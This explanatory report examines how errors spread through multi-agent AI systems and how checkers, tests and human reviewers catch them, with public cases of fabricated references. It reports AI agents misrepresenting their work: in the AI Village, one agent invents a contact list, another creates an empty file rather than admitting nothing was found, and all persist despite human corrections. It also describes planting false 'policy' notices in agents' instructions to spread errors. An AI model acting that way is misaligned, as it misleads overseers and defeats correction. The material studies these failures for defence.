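In groups where every agent reads every other, a β of 0.37 best fitted the researchers' data. At that value, one colleague would persuade an agent 37% of the time, and three would do so 75% of the time. The three may all have taken the claim from the same source, in which case the agent gives extra weight to repetition that adds no evidence. This is one route to false consensus, in which agents agree on a wrong conclusion through deference or shared blind spots.

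The model also predicts that a rare error will grow if β × ρ is greater than δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. If four agents all read one another, ρ is 3 and β × ρ is 1.11, far above the fitted δ of 0.025. In a one-way pipeline like the grant office, ρ is zero, so the model predicts that a rare error will not grow, but one false figure can still pass down the line and reach the applicant.

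Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in groups that included a reviewer. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it seldom reached the final output, and the highest rate in any test was 46.7%. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in five of the six frameworks.

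An error therefore seems to travel furthest when agents treat the form it arrives in as authoritative. They treat the case summary in the grant office this way because every later agent works from it. How far an error spreads also depends on which agent it starts in. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole group, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of it.

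Xie and colleagues also report that more contaminated work builds up before later corrections. A correction at the second step followed an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step followed 3.9. This measure would rise with almost any delay because it counts the bad work produced before the correction, so it does not show that late corrections fail.

Their defence splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and sends rejected claims back to the agent that wrote them. In its strictest setting, it kept the error out of the final output in 94% of runs. With checking on but blocking off, it did so in 3.1% of runs, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. Singh and Pawar's end check had the same weakness, since it could identify an error and do nothing about it.

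Newer models tend to resist bad information better, though not all do. In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

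In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If a ministry told its agents to be more sceptical, that might protect them from an unreliable source, but it would also make them slower to believe the one agent that had noticed something important.

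### The contact list that never existed

In mid-2025, a false consensus formed in public in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, and all share a group chat. Four agents were organising an event in San Francisco: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of reporting that it could find no list.

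All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list consisting of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

The agents' memories helped the belief persist. Each agent keeps notes that it reads in later sessions, so an agent that had written down the list as a fact would read it the next day as something it already knew. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, reproduces a human organiser's message about a related belief, that the sign-up form had lost some responses. The organiser told the agents that this was false, and that one of them had probably made it up before they all recorded it in memory.

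True and useful information did not always last as well as errors did. Gemini made artwork for the event and emailed an image to the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest is still unsure why only some information enters the agents' collective memory.

Mixing models from three companies did not stop the error, though one case is not enough to tell whether four copies of o3 would have done worse. AI Digest observed that o3 invented things more often than the others, and that the others tended to take its statements at face value and store them as facts. Different models may make different mistakes but still accept the same mistake from another model. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Such a label would have shown that Sonnet had made the list itself.

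The wasted time did little damage, and 23 people came to the event. In a public office, the equivalent of the empty file is an official record. Once the executor has stored the association's income as €262,000, an agent that handles next year's application may find the figure in the ministry's own database and have no reason to doubt it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how repeated summaries make this worse, because eventually only the conclusion remains and the next agent accepts it as fact. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend a check before any agent writes to a shared memory.

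### Reading the source, and when to do it

If an office can give only some of its agents access to the source, it has to decide which ones. To make that choice, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same task with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. This let them separate the mistakes an agent added from those it received. They tested six arrangements of agents, all running on Qwen models, and gave the agent that added the most error a search tool for relevant documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over the same system without search, while the amount of text processed rose by 16%. The gain in accuracy combines the benefit of having documents with the benefit of giving them to the right agent.

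The best time to consult the source is less certain. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied a record that exists in 16 copies, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three copies at random and overwrites one copy with the value it thinks most likely. If it follows the majority, the error tends to spread while more than half the copies are wrong and to die out once fewer than half are. A source check overwrites a random copy with the true value. After k checks, the share of wrong copies has fallen on average from 7/8 to about 7/8 × e^(−k/16), so reaching one half takes:

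16 × ln(7/4) ≈ 9 checks

With nine checks, the group eventually recovers only 52% of the time, because the checks sometimes land on copies that are already right, and a group close to the halfway point can tip in either direction. It takes 23 checks for the group to recover 95% of the time.

Gupta then replaced the ideal majority rule with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Each trial had 128 updates, including 12 source checks. These checks came at the start, at even intervals or at the end.

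| When the checks came | Copies wrong at the end, GPT-4.1 mini | Copies wrong at the end, GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34% | 51% |
| Spread evenly | 60% | 42% |
| At the end | 46% | 31% |

The results differed between the two models, and there were only 18 trials for each combination of model and schedule. Gupta compared the early and late schedules with the even one for each model, and the confidence intervals for all four differences included zero. The experiment therefore does not establish that any schedule is best. The late schedule also has a built-in advantage, because Gupta measured the result immediately after the last check. Even after the burst of correct information from early checks, GPT-4.1 mini ended with every copy wrong in 6 trials, compared with every copy right in 11.

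A much simpler method worked better than any schedule. The system reads the source once and writes the true value to all 16 copies, which removes the error completely. When somebody in the grant office finds the association's real income, the ministry should correct the case summary, the recommendation, the letter and the database record together. If it corrects only the letter, the next agent to open the file will find €214,000 in one place and €262,000 in three.

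## When does an AI checker catch what the drafter got wrong?

A checker in the grant office that never sees the accounts will approve the false income of €262,000, and one that reads the letter first may accept the letter's figure. The ministry can also change which model does the checking, what information it gets about the case, and what it compares the work with. Some of these changes help much more than others.

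### Ways to separate the checker from the drafter

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes several ways a reviewing model can be independent of the drafter. It can review in a fresh session, without seeing the drafter's conversation. It can review only once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It can have a role that isn't subordinate to the drafter's, or it can be a different model, usually from another company. An office can also withhold the original instructions so that the reviewer judges only the document.

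None of these changes gives the checker new facts about the case. To give it new facts, the office has to provide the source or an external test, meaning one whose result does not depend on a model's opinion.

| Change | Example in the grant office | What the checker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The drafter's model reviews the letter without its earlier conversation | The accounts, and anything the model did not know the first time |
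| Different model | Another company's model reviews the letter | The accounts |
| Different information | The checker sees the letter and the fund's rules, but not the recommendation | The accounts |
| Access to the source | The checker reads the scanned accounts | Any guarantee that it reads the right column |
| External test | Software looks up the association in the register of non-profits | An answer to anything the register does not cover |

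### Does a second model find more errors?

Song tested the first three changes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, ranging from false facts to missing functions. Song compared ten kinds of review in 900 sessions. Claude reviewed its own work in four ways, and three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each reviewed it with and without the original request.

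Single reviews found fewer than half of the errors. In a fresh session, Claude found 27.1% on average, about the same as the 28.3% it found in the session where it had written the work. GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, found 38% to 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, found 20% to 24%. Asking Claude to review a second time in the same session scored worst on a combined measure that rewards errors found and penalises false alarms. This was the only method that differed significantly from a fresh-session review.

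Pairs of reviews found more errors than single reviews. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. The first Claude review found 56 errors; the second Claude review added 8, and the GPT-5.4 review added 29.

Much of this gain may have come from using a better reviewer, since GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, while two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.184). The experiment therefore supports adding a strong outside reviewer, but it does not show that the drafter's model should do one of the two reviews.

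The two models also missed some of the same errors, as the voting panels discussed earlier did. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors:

1 − (94/150) × (86/150) = 0.641

The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. Claude scored higher than every outside model on code, but lower than all of them on the tutorials, which are closer to a decision letter. Song did not test whether these differences were significant. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. A checker with old training data might similarly reject a letter for citing a rule that the ministry adopted last month.

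Song gives several warnings about the data:

- A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. Pointing to the right line was enough to earn credit, even for a reviewer that misunderstood the error.
- The raw output of the Claude reviews no longer exists. Song excluded one set of records because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified.
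- In the first round of reviews, which supplied the main comparison, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English. The program compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted what Claude found.
- The main comparison used one of the better combinations of reviews. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.
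- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. Nothing in its reviews suggests that it saw the answers.

These problems make the size of the gain uncertain. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) provides some supporting evidence from real software, describing a 31-day search for flaws in widely used programs. Agents running on Claude had approved 19 proposed fixes to one program, and OpenAI's Codex then found errors in three of them. Agarwal worked alone and did not test how much each part of the method contributed. Both results suggest that an outside model is worth adding, but even the best pair in Song's experiment missed 65 of the 150 errors.

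### When a checker's warning goes nowhere

A checker can also detect an error without stopping it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was already in service, but the study used generated test conversations rather than real customer traffic. A language model judged whether the agent in each conversation had understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the service. The model could also note any suspected bug.

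A separate gate determined whether the conversation passed. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The gate did not use the judge's scores or notes.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the confirmation of an order or the cart's contents. The judge had no category for such faults, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. All 220 conversations passed the gate. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should have checked the cart for dairy first, but the judge recorded this fault under brand voice too.

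The grant office could make the same mistake with a badly designed form. If the checker can mark a letter only for tone, template and completeness, it may record a doubtful income figure as a problem of clarity. The letter will still go out unless the software controlling the executor takes the checker's notes into account.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them block a conversation. An office should measure false alarms before doing so. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, but when two people separately labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The sample may not be representative of the 220 conversations, and each person missed some defects, but the gap still suggests that many of the judge's notes were wrong. Instead of blocking the conversation, each note could trigger a specific test, such as comparing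 the cart with the order. In the grant office, a note about the income could prompt someone to compare the letter with the scan.

An office can estimate how many faulty cases it has from the share that its gate flags, but only if it knows how well the gate works:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a gate catches 20% of faulty conversations and never raises a false alarm. If it flags 10% of conversations, then half of all conversations are faulty. If a gate flags none, the office can't infer the true rate from that result. In one batch of 100 conversations, the coffee brand's gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

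### One agent or a team?

An office could divide the checking among several agents instead of adding a second opinion. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) tested this on 300 invented credit memos. Each memo had to meet six requirements, which gave 1,800 items with known answers, 664 of them defective. A single agent checked all six requirements at once, while in a team of three agents on the same model, each checked two. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5.

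Some defects came with a plausible explanation. One memo gave the applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 but used NT$31,700 to test whether the applicant could afford the loan, on the grounds that the rest was occasional overtime. The requirement did not allow that adjustment. A single agent missed some of these explained defects on three models, and on those models the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of them.

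The team of agents also raised more false alarms than the single agent on all four models and processed 2.2 to 2.4 times as much text. When Liu weighted missed defects and false alarms equally, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. Sonnet 5.5 had the least to gain because its single agent already caught 99.4% of the defects with almost no false alarms.

Some of the false alarms arose because each agent had only some of the requirements. On Sonnet 5.5, the agent checking that the memo used the same income throughout flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance, which was part of another agent's arithmetic check. The single agent, which had both requirements, did not make this mistake. When Liu showed every agent the full list of requirements, false alarms fell from 1.3% to 0.3% on Sonnet 5.5 and from 2.5% to 1.3% on Haiku 5.5, but did not fall on the smaller Qwen model.

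The team called the model three times, so Liu also ran the single agent three times. Defects were much more common in these memos than they would be in most offices. The table below therefore applies Haiku 5.5's rates to 10,000 items, of which 2% (200) are wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one review | 165 | 127 |
| Team of three | 175 | 245 |
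| Team of three, each shown the full list | 172 | 127 |
| One agent, three reviews, flag if at least two do | 169 | 29 |
| One agent, three reviews, flag if any does | 186 | 284 |

Compared with one review, the team catches about 10 more errors and raises about 118 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least 11 times as much as a false alarm. With p as the share of items that are wrong, the general condition is:

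cost of a missed error / cost of a false alarm > (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in catch rate) × (1 − p) / p

Missing a wrong refusal could cost an association €18,000, while a false alarm might take up ten minutes of an official's time, so a ministry could reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer wrong refusals. But in Liu's calculations, repeating the single review was a better choice than using the ordinary team. With 2% of items wrong, the ordinary team never had the lowest expected cost, on any model or at any cost ratio tested.

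These results depend partly on how Liu instructed the agents. In the main test, the agents had to decide each requirement once, with no more than three sentences of reasoning. Without that instruction, on a set of 100 memos, the team was less accurate than the single agent with the larger Qwen model and Sonnet 5.5, but more accurate with Haiku 5.5. Liu may also have overstated the harm from the team's false alarms, because in many of them the team quoted a sentence that was defective under a different requirement.

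Every defect was an inconsistency within the memo, so a careful reader could find it without any other document. The wrong income in the library association's letter doesn't contradict anything else in the letter, so a reader could not find it from the letter alone.

### How coordination changes the errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on longer tasks, including financial research, web searches and software repair. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the teams had the same computing budget as the single agents. The figures below come from the main text's analysis of 260 combinations of model, team and task. The abstract still describes an earlier analysis of 180.

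On average, the teams did almost exactly as well as single agents, but results varied greatly by task. In financial research, adding a coordinator that divided the work among other agents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The agents could research news, company filings and business operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. An office could therefore have separate agents look up an applicant's registration and earlier grants, but splitting a single chain of reasoning among agents may make the results worse.

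The abstract also states that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong results. When errors are counted as failed tasks, the paper puts the ratio of team errors to single-agent errors at about 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three kinds of team.

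Software joined the independent agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result does not apply to a panel that decides by majority. The measure of error amplification did not significantly predict success after the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

Coordination reduced some kinds of error and introduced others. Single agents left out needed context at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. The most elaborate teams had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. They had coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting tasks, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator.

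Adding agents also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, the study's most robust finding. An office whose single checker already works well may therefore gain little from a team. Mixing models did not reliably help. In a small test on web searches, teams with a coordinator and a mixture of models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

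### A team that can reject its own work

The most favourable evidence for teams of AI agents comes from a company that sells one. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system at their company, Isotopes AI, in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. A planning agent writes the tests the result must pass, and the user approves the plan before work begins. Other agents write code to process the data. Critics, which run on models from a different company, can then reject the work and send it back.

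Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed the critics at the first attempt. The critics sent back work in the other 392, and users rejected the final result in 41 of these. The researchers count the remaining 481 sessions, or 92.1%, as successes because users did not reject the results, so the successes include any errors that users missed. The researchers also could not measure how often the critics rejected good work. The reported fall in the error rate from 75% to 7.9% was therefore not measured against known right answers.

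A smaller test, which did have a known answer, required the system to match nine invoices against an expense report and find a $40 discrepancy. The system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent, which sounded highly confident every time. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. These results are encouraging for separate critics, but all the trials used the same task, and the difference in success rates could be due to chance (p is about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples).

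The system's critics seem to have worked best when they had something definite to check. On the invoices, they found missing invoice numbers, dates and totals, which a program can recognise as empty fields. In the customer sessions, the critics that examined code and charts resolved 344 of the 392 cases, while the critic that judged the overall result resolved only 7 of the remaining 48. Those 48 were probably harder, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the errors that reached users to ambiguous requests, personal preferences and unusual cases, which the critics lacked the information to judge.

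### Tests that do not depend on a model's opinion

An external test can settle a question that many agents have got wrong. In one of Agarwal's searches, more than 80 agents endorsed a claim that OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, had a security flaw. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the program responded to altered ones. Ten of the agents were assigned specifically to review the claim, and all ten confirmed it. An agent in a fresh session then ran the program on three test cases. Both tests with a wrong key produced the same response, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them. The reviewers had all relied on the same false assumption about how the program behaved.

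Tests can mislead too. In another search, a program written to detect whether software leaked secret data was detecting its own calculations instead. An office must check what a test measures before relying on the result. It also needs to look for both false alarms and real flaws that were wrongly dismissed. Agarwal's agents once unanimously dismissed a real flaw because they thought triggering it required a 174-megabyte file, too large to be a practical threat. Another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger it, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked.

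Mathematics has a particularly strong external test. A mathematician or an AI agent can write a proof for a proof assistant, such as Lean, which checks every step by fixed rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes such software as a sound verifier, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. The software will reject invalid proofs even if thousands of agents share a blind spot or defer to one another. More agents can therefore make more attempts without making a false result more likely to pass. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question, because the software will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

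Other sciences have weaker tests. Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from flawed ones. A physical experiment is a useful check only if the measurement is reliable. An automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

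Decisions about eligibility, policy and law usually have no equivalent of a proof assistant. This makes repeated attempts risky, because each new draft gives a persuasive error another chance to pass. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of faulty letters, and an office keeps redrafting a faulty letter until one version passes. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten faulty drafts passes is:

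1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%

With a sound proof checker, that chance would be zero however many faulty proofs the agents submitted.

Some parts of a decision can still be checked externally. The grant office could look up the library association in the official register to confirm that it is a non-profit. Software can apply the €250,000 limit without error once it has the right income. A tax record might reveal the mistaken figure if the law allows the ministry to consult it.

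The fund's remaining rule is harder to test. Suppose the association already has a ministry grant to widen its entrance. Whether the ramp is part of the same project depends on what the rule means and why the ministry adopted it. Two experienced officials could disagree, and the first authoritative answer might come from an appeal after the letter has gone out. More agents could list arguments on both sides, but the ministry can't settle the question by checking a register or running a program.

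## What has already gone wrong in public institutions?

South Africa's communications department, the World Bank, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recently published documents that cited nonexistent articles. Anyone can check whether a cited article exists by looking for it in the journal. In each case, someone outside the institution found the false references after publication.

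### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies spent months drafting a national AI policy that proposed several new bodies, including a regulator, an ethics board and an ombudsperson. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, the process involved civil servants, consultations on the subject matter and a review by the minister. The Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the Government Gazette published it for public comment on 10 April.

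The news outlet News24 then checked the bibliography and found that at least six of the 67 academic references were to articles that did not exist, although the journals were real. A search can miss a real article, so News24 also asked the journals. Editors at three of them, including *AI & Society* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, confirmed that their journals had never published the articles. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the other 61 references are genuine.

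Communications Minister Solly Malatsi withdrew South Africa's draft AI policy on 27 April, 17 days after it was published. In Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026), Malatsi admits the department failed to spot the false references before releasing the draft. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, but gave no date for a new version.

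The damage was limited because the policy was still a draft and had not bound anyone, but readers could no longer tell which proposals had real research behind them without checking the whole bibliography. The false references don't prove that any of the proposals was a bad idea. An ombudsperson for AI, for example, might still be useful.

### The World Bank's obesity report

In March 2025 the World Bank published *Nourishing Tomorrow*, a report on how food systems contribute to obesity in South Asia. Three of its four authors worked for the Bank. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes how Muhammad Azam, of Government College University Lahore, found several problems with the report. Azam has studied sports science research in predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and do little or no real review. Azam looked into the report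 after a member of a WhatsApp group for sports scientists mentioned that it cited some publications Azam knew to be suspect.

Retraction Watch, a news site that covers errors and misconduct in research, then checked 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of them (9.5%) did not exist. It also checked 32 of the 218 references to reports, policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. This share is much higher, but the evidence is weaker because web pages move, old reports disappear, and the article does not explain how the site chose those 32. The check therefore does not show that the same share of the other 186 is false.

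When Retraction Watch sent its evidence to the Bank, it was told that the Bank was removing the report for review and would republish it with a note describing any corrections. The Bank did not answer a question about how it reviews reports, so it is unclear whether anyone had been responsible for checking the references. Readers had downloaded the report 133 times by then. Removing it from the website does not correct those copies or any work based on them.

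### The US teen pregnancy grants

The HHS case is more complicated because some of the references resembled real articles and the dispute was mostly about other things. For 2026, Congress set aside $101 million for programmes that reduce teen pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones. On 23 June 2026, HHS published funding notices under which both kinds of programme now had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", the notices' term for knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants.

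Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education non-profit sued. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles the notices cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of articles the same authors had published in different journals.

The plaintiffs' first brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), describes two of the real articles. HHS had cited one to support a claim about adolescents' sexual decisions, but the article analysed infection rates among adults with multiple partners. HHS had cited the other for the claim that girls who receive body literacy education are more likely to remain abstinent, but that article reviewed family planning methods based on fertility awareness.

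A quick search could have missed these two faults, because it would have found a real article with the right author and nearly the right title. To find them, a checker had to open the article and compare it with the sentence it was cited to support.

In its *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS argued that a full review would show that the department had considered the available evidence. It made this argument without mentioning the false references. Five days later, Hennepin County pointed out in its *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that HHS had offered no defence of them.

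Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy on 19 August 2026. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) notes that the notices cite studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" they are cited for. Cooper relied on Talmor's count of five out of seven, which HHS had not disputed.

The false references were a small part of Cooper's reasoning. Cooper concluded that the policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not made or explained reasonably. Some of its terms were too vague for grant holders to follow, including a ban on "normalizing" sexual activity among minors. Several requirements went against the evidence, and HHS had not acknowledged how far it was departing from its earlier policy. The false references appear in one paragraph of the discussion of evidence,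 where Cooper also points out that HHS conceded in its own notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide".

Most of these objections would apply even if all seven references had been genuine. The ruling therefore does not establish that a false reference is enough to make a policy unlawful. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) overstates the ruling when it reports that a judge found HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist.

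The ruling is also preliminary. Cooper warned that conclusions reached on a fast schedule, without the full administrative record, might change. HHS may not apply the policy while the case continues, but the judge did not restore the cancelled grants because it was unclear whether the court had the power to do so. Langreo (2026) reports in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* that more than 50 programmes lost funding. HHS had not filed a notice of appeal as of 1 September, according to Crosscheck.

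These losses are real, but the false references may not have caused them. The plaintiffs say one of them had laid off ten employees by 20 July after losing its grant. In its cancellation letters, HHS said it was ending the grants because some teaching materials normalised sexual activity and were not appropriate for the pupils' age. The false references were cited instead to support the body literacy requirement for future grants.

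HHS had already had a warning in May 2025, when its report on Americans' health also cited studies that readers could not find, according to Techdirt's strongly critical commentary *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). If HHS introduced a check on references after that, the check did not stop these notices.

### Did AI write these documents?

All three cases have entered the public debate as AI failures, but the evidence for this varies.

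| Document | What the institution said about AI | Who else linked the errors to AI |
|---|---|---|
| South African draft policy | The minister called unverified AI output the most plausible explanation | Journalists |
| World Bank report | Its statement did not mention AI | Retraction Watch, only by noting that language models often produce false references |
| HHS grant notices | Its defence of the policy did not address the question | The plaintiffs inferred it, and the judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" |

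AI use is therefore an inference in every case. The inference is strongest for South Africa, where the minister in charge of the department made it. Cooper described a typical sign of AI use but did not find that HHS had used AI, and the case did not depend on whether it had.

The inference is reasonable because a language model without a search tool composes a reference from patterns in its training data, so it can combine a real journal, a real researcher and a title that sounds right. A person working from the article is more likely to get a page number or a year wrong. But people also invent references, and they copy bad ones from other bibliographies without opening the articles. Retraction Watch asked the World Bank's authors how the references got into their report, and they did not respond directly.

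None of these accounts describes several agents working together. In these cases, people approved text that AI had probably drafted, so the cases are only indirect evidence about agent pipelines. They cannot show how often one agent defers to another, or how often an agent that carries out decisions acts on a mistake.

They do show that several stages of approval can all miss the same fault. South Africa's draft went through officials, the minister and the Cabinet. A Cabinet member might reasonably assume the department had checked the bibliography, just as the checker in the invented grant office assumes the case summary is right. Another approval of the same kind, from a person or an agent, would have made little difference.

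A well-designed pipeline might have done better than these institutions at finding nonexistent articles, because software can look up 67 references in a few minutes and flag those with no match. Deciding whether a real article supports a particular claim is harder, and an agent could get that wrong too.

### Errors that never become cases

These examples include only the errors that came to light, and some errors are much easier to expose than others. Because of this selection effect, the known cases differ from the unknown ones, so we cannot conclude from them that false references are the main danger.

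A false reference in a published document is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can read the document, search for the article and ask the journal's editor about it. The grant office's refusal letter, by contrast, goes only to the library association. A journalist who obtained the letter could not prove the mistake without the association's accounts, which may not be public.

The number of known cases of any error depends on two things:

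known cases = errors made × chance that each one comes to light

A list of known cases can be misleading, because outsiders may expose some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a government publishes 10 documents with false references in a year, and its offices make 1,000 decisions from misread files. If outsiders expose half of the documents but only one in 500 of the decisions, the public will hear about five documents with false references and two misread files. False references will look like the bigger problem, although misread files are 100 times as common. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

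Even when a wrong decision comes to light, it may never be recorded as an AI failure. People suspect a language model when a decision cites a nonexistent article, but a figure taken from the wrong column looks like a clerical mistake. Unless the office discloses that an agent read the file, the applicant has no reason to suspect one. Lists of AI failures will therefore overrepresent errors that look typical of AI relative to errors a person could also have made.

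Finding these errors also takes someone with a reason to look. The HHS plaintiffs had lost their grants and had lawyers to examine every footnote. Azam already knew which journals to distrust. False references make an obvious news story when they appear in an AI policy or in an expensive report that consultants sold to a government. A routine report with few readers and no opponents may never get the same attention. Wrong calculations can continue for years even when they affect many people, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe.

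Three cases also cannot show how common false references are, because documents that pass a check don't make the news. Estimating a rate requires examining a whole set of documents, including those nobody has complained about. Researchers have begun to do this for academic papers. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found that 2.6% of papers published in 2025 contained at least one potentially hallucinated reference, up from 0.3% in 2024. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found over 100 such references in at least 53 papers, or about 1.3% of the total.

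A government could screen its own publications in the same way at little cost. It would then know how often references were false, but not how often agents misread files, miscalculated or left out facts. To measure those errors, officials would have to compare a random sample of decisions with the original files, as the grant office could do with its passed letters.

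## Can a human reviewer catch what the agents missed?

The grant office could put an official between the checker and the executor, so that no letter leaves without a person's approval. A person who must approve each action is called a human in the loop, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. Organisations that use agents already depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Whether an official would have stopped the library association's letter depends largely on working conditions that the ministry sets.

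### What the reviewer needs

The letter and the case summary both give the income as €262,000, so an official who receives only those two documents cannot find the error by reading them carefully. The official needs the scanned accounts, enough bookkeeping knowledge to tell which column covers the last full financial year, time to find the figure, and the authority to hold the letter.

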